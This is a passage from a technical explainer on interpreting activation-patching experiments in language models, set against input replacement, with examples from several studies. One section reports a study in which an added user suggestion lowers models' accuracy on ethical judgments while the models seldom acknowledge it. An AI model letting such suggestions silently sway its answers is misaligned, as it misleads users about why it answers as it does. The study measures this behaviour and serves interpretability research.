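Luo and colleagues tested fluency and the strength of the concept, but not whether the corrected states avoid hidden pathways. One could test this directly by planting such pathways and comparing how often the answer depends on them before and after the projection. Luo and colleagues also suggest using the diffusion model's loss to flag unusual activations. The loss would need its own threshold, set using held-out natural activations, and it would still describe only the patched site, not the computation that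 follows.

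## When the two interventions give different answers

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model uses the subject's gender to choose a pronoun. The experimenter can replace "king" with "queen" in the input, or copy the "queen" vector into the "king" run. Each intervention may or may not change the pronoun, and each of the four combinations of results leaves different explanations open, even if the code works and the sample is large.

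| Input replacement | Patch | Explanations still open | Most useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The patch changes the represented gender, or it only favours the word "she" | Keep the patch and change what the rest of the prompt requires |
| Effect | No effect | Wrong site, gender spread over several sites, or an offset by later layers | Widen the patch until it covers the whole layer |
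| No effect | Effect | Off-support state, or gender encoded but normally blocked | Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges |
| No effect | No effect | Gender unused, or opposite effects that cancel | Patch the heads and MLPs separately |

### Both change the answer

Agreement between the two interventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same pair of prompts. Even if matched nulls rule out the other differences between "king" and "queen", the patch might only raise the logit of "she". A different continuation can test this. If the patch changed the represented gender, it should also change the model's prediction after "The king hurt" from "himself" to "herself".

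In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve ran a test of this kind. They trained models to track a state through a sequence of moves, then flipped one hidden bit in a state's internal representation without changing the written text. The rules of the task determine what the next move does to that bit. On two versions of the task, the models applied the move to the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When the experimenters kept the edit and changed the move, the models' predictions changed accordingly, whereas an edit that only favoured one answer would have favoured it after both moves.

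### An input effect without a patch effect

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives the usual explanation for a failed patch, that the information was encoded elsewhere. This is often right, because the site where patching has the most effect moves as the computation proceeds. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, patching had the largest effect at the token stating a fact up to layer 14, at the question's tokens in layers 16 to 22, and at the final token after that.

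A patch at the right position can also fail because it is at the wrong layer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), a 64-layer Qwen model had to identify the language of a passage and look up that language's symbol in a table. Mazaheri copied activations from a run with a passage in another language into the position where the model answers. The patch had no detectable effect on the answer through layer 33, but it had an effect at layer 36. Between about layers 36 and 39, attention brings information about the language to that position in a form that later layers use. Mazaheri cautions that the lack of effect at earlier layers does not show that this information was absent, since the model may have encoded it in a form that the patch destroyed.

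A patch may also have little effect because the variable is distributed across several sites. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed a movie review from positive to negative by replacing an adjective and a verb. Patching either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. If the review's sentiment depended on twenty such words, the effect of patching each one might be too small to detect. Later layers may also offset the patch, for example by copying the old value back from another position. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found an average effect of about zero for every group of layers in LLaMA-2 13B, and acknowledges that single-layer patches cannot distinguish distributed processing from a local site that the patches missed.

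In an extreme case, Shih and colleagues patched one layer, which had almost no effect compared with also patching the final token in every later layer. The last of those patches sets the vector from which the model computes its next token, so together they must affect that token exactly as replacing the whole prompt would.

The best next step is to patch more positions in the same layer, because the result of patching all of them is known. If the two prompts align token by token, it must match the full effect of replacing the input. If a single other position produces the whole effect, the original site was wrong. If the effect grows with each added position, the variable is distributed across positions. If the effect appears only when a particular set of positions is patched together, the positions may be redundant or later layers may be restoring the old value. Freezing the components of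 those later layers can show which explanation is right.

### A patch effect without an input effect

A patch may change the answer when no comparable change to the text does. Searching for a prompt that produces the patched state will almost always fail. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves this for random vectors and extends the proof to mean-difference vectors. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one position almost surely fails to match that prompt's activation at the next. The proof covers harmless edits as well as misleading ones, so the absence of a matching prompt does not show whether a patch is misleading.

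Comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole state is more informative. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz counted 4,300 sites where patching the direction learned by DAS had a significant positive effect but patching the whole state did not, even when they also copied one other part of the same layer. The median effect was 4% of the total input effect, but about one in ten exceeded 43%. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of the summed effect.

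The other explanation is that the model encodes the variable but does not use it in its answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of negated statements. Probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. Training these models further into assistants corrected this. Laubrock exchanged activations between the base and assistant versions and found that, by the middle layers, the correction was at the positions after the statement. In such a base model, changing a statement from true to false may have little effect on the answer, even though the model encodes the statement's truth.

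Reasoning models may offer a similar case. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies hidden states from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run that asks only for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same method and notes that a state can recover the right answer even if the reasoning it came from ended in a wrong answer. The model may have computed the right answer and then failed to write it. But the experiment tests every token of the reasoning in three layers, so a few states could succeed by luck. Copying in states from unrelated questions would show how often that happens.

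Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges is the best single test here. It should remove an effect that depends on a silent unit, but a variable that is normally blocked could still act through ordinary activity. The ranges have to be measured on prompts that include some where the model does use the variable, or the blocked variable's pathway will look unnatural too. As with the planted pathways, clamping each neuron separately can still miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

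### No effect from either

Finding no effect from either intervention is the best evidence that a model does not use a variable, but opposite effects can also cancel. For example, "queen" might raise the logit of "she" through gender and lower it through some other association, and patching the whole vector would transfer both effects.

Patching effects can also average to almost zero while being large on individual prompts, if they vary enough between prompts. For example, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports a mean effect of 0.32 in Mistral 7B on one type of question, with a spread of ±0.96. Plotting the results for each prompt would show this variation and requires no new runs.

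An experimenter can look for cancellation within a site by patching the attention and MLP outputs separately. At layer 39 of the Qwen model, Mazaheri found that copying the attention output improved the rank of the donor's language among all vocabulary items, in a readout of the residual stream, by a factor of about 40, while copying the MLP output worsened it by a factor of about 2.5. The two effects cancelled only partially, so patching the whole stream still worked.

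The experimenter should choose which parts to patch before seeing their effects. Suppose that a patch changes the state by (1, 0) and the output equals the second coordinate. The whole patch has no effect, but patching only along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by +½, and patching only along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −½. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, such opposing directions exist whenever the state changes and the output is sensitive to some direction, so finding them with a search is not evidence that the network contains two competing signals. Heads and MLPs are better parts to test because the architecture defines them.

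### A suggestion that models rarely mention

Im, Oldfield and colleagues found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that changing the input had an effect that activation patching only partly reproduced. They gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, accounts of real ethical disputes and asked whether the author was in the wrong. The counterfactual prompt added one sentence: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

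This suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek. In 500 responses per model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found 4 acknowledgements of the suggestion in Gemma and 113 in DeepSeek.

Two sampled responses usually diverge within the first few words, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore held the response fixed. They generated one response to the prompt with the suggestion and one to the prompt without it, then had the model read each response after both prompts. At every token of the response, they compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. The response text was identical in both runs, so any difference came from the prompt.

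Their measure of recovery is

recovery = 1 − KL(target ‖ patched) / KL(target ‖ source),

with each KL divergence averaged over the tokens. "Source" refers to the probabilities under the prompt that the model reads, and "target" to those under the other prompt. If the divergence is 0.10 before the patch and 0.08 after it, recovery is 20%. A patch that moves the probabilities away from the target gives a negative value.

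To decide where to patch, they first trained a small network to edit the residual stream at a middle layer so that the output matched the target. The edits that contributed most were often at the tokens of the question, which follows the suggestion, and at filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They then removed the trained network and tested these locations by copying in activations from the run with the other prompt.

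Patching both groups of tokens recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times less. The selected tokens therefore carry more of the suggestion's influence than typical tokens, but any added sentence might affect them the same way. Replacing the suggestion with a neutral sentence of the same length would test this.

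### What the missing 80% means

These figures do not imply that more than 80% of the suggestion's influence takes another route, because recovery is not a share of influence. When two distributions are close, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in logits. If a patch moves the logits a fraction f of the way to the target,

recovery ≈ 1 − (1 − f)².

By this approximation, recoveries of 16.2% and 19.3% mean that the logits moved only 8.5% and 10.2% of the way. A patch could also transfer more of the influence than these percentages but lose some of the recovery by disturbing something else.

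Some of the missing influence may be at other tokens in the response, and some may come directly from the suggestion, whose tokens exist in only one of the two prompts. Later layers can still read those tokens when a patch is meant to remove the suggestion's influence, but they have no such tokens to read when a patch is meant to add it. Patching every shared token therefore may not give 100% recovery, although it would if the prompts aligned.

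The trained network recovered more than the patches did (47.8% in DeepSeek), but this does not measure how much influence passes through the middle layer, because the network was trained to match the output and may have found routes that the model does not normally use. When Im and colleagues instead trained the network to match the target activations, it matched them better, but recovery fell to 20.4% in DeepSeek and below zero in Gemma.

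Fixing the response also excludes any effect a suggestion has on later sentences by changing an earlier one. The 19.3% therefore describes the shift in next-token probabilities when the earlier text is the same, and cannot be applied to the 9.8-point fall in DeepSeek's accuracy.

The most useful further check would be to patch every token the two prompts share. If recovery rose to nearly 100%, the missing influence would be at shared tokens outside the two selected groups. If it stayed low, later layers probably depend on direct access to the suggestion.

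### Swapping the letter or the answer

Two counterfactual inputs can change the output in the same way and still test different parts of a computation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies how Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. One question states that an object is white and asks for its colour. The table shows the two options that change.

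| Prompt | First line | Second line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) white | (B) grey | A, on the first line |
| Letters swapped | (B) white | (A) grey | B, on the first line |
| Contents swapped | (A) grey | (B) white | B, on the second line |

Both swaps change the right answer from A to B, so we cannot tell them apart from the models' answers alone. Inside the models, swapping the letters leaves the winning line unchanged, while swapping the contents changes both the line and the letter.

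Just after the last option, probes could identify the winning line but not its letter. They could identify the letter only near the point where the models answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and later connect it to a letter.

They then patched the subspace that these probes use. The effect was negligible just after the last option and rose sharply at the opening bracket before the answer. The negligible early effect is unsurprising when the letters are swapped, because the winning line is the same in both runs and patching that signal should change nothing. When the contents are swapped, the same result is evidence that this subspace does not control the answer from that token alone, though other tokens may still carry the winning line.

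Wong and colleagues also patched the line break after each option, replacing either the whole vector or only a single direction that predicts whether the option is correct. They matched the options in the two runs by content ("white" to "white") or by letter (A to A). They scored each patch by how much of the gap in the original answer's logit it closed.

| Model and swap | Whole vector, matched by content | Whole vector, matched by letter | One direction, matched by content | One direction, matched by letter |
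|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters | 1.02 | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama, contents | 0.70 | 0.18 | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, letters | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, contents | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Wong and colleagues interpret the scores for the single direction as evidence that it is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by content hardly changes anything. "White" is correct in both runs and "grey" is wrong in both, so each option's value along a direction for correctness should already be similar in the two runs. Matching by letter marks the option labelled A as correct, which would favour A even if the direction contained no information about letters. Measuring the size of each edit, as in any check of target engagement, would test this.

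An experimenter could separate the winning line from its letter by swapping the whole lines, so that "(B) grey" comes before "(A) white". The winning line moves from first to second, but the right answer is still A, so input replacement should not change the answer. The experimenter would then copy the full state after the last option from this run into the original run. If later layers use the winning line's position from that site, the patched model should answer B, even though the unpatched model answers A to both prompts.
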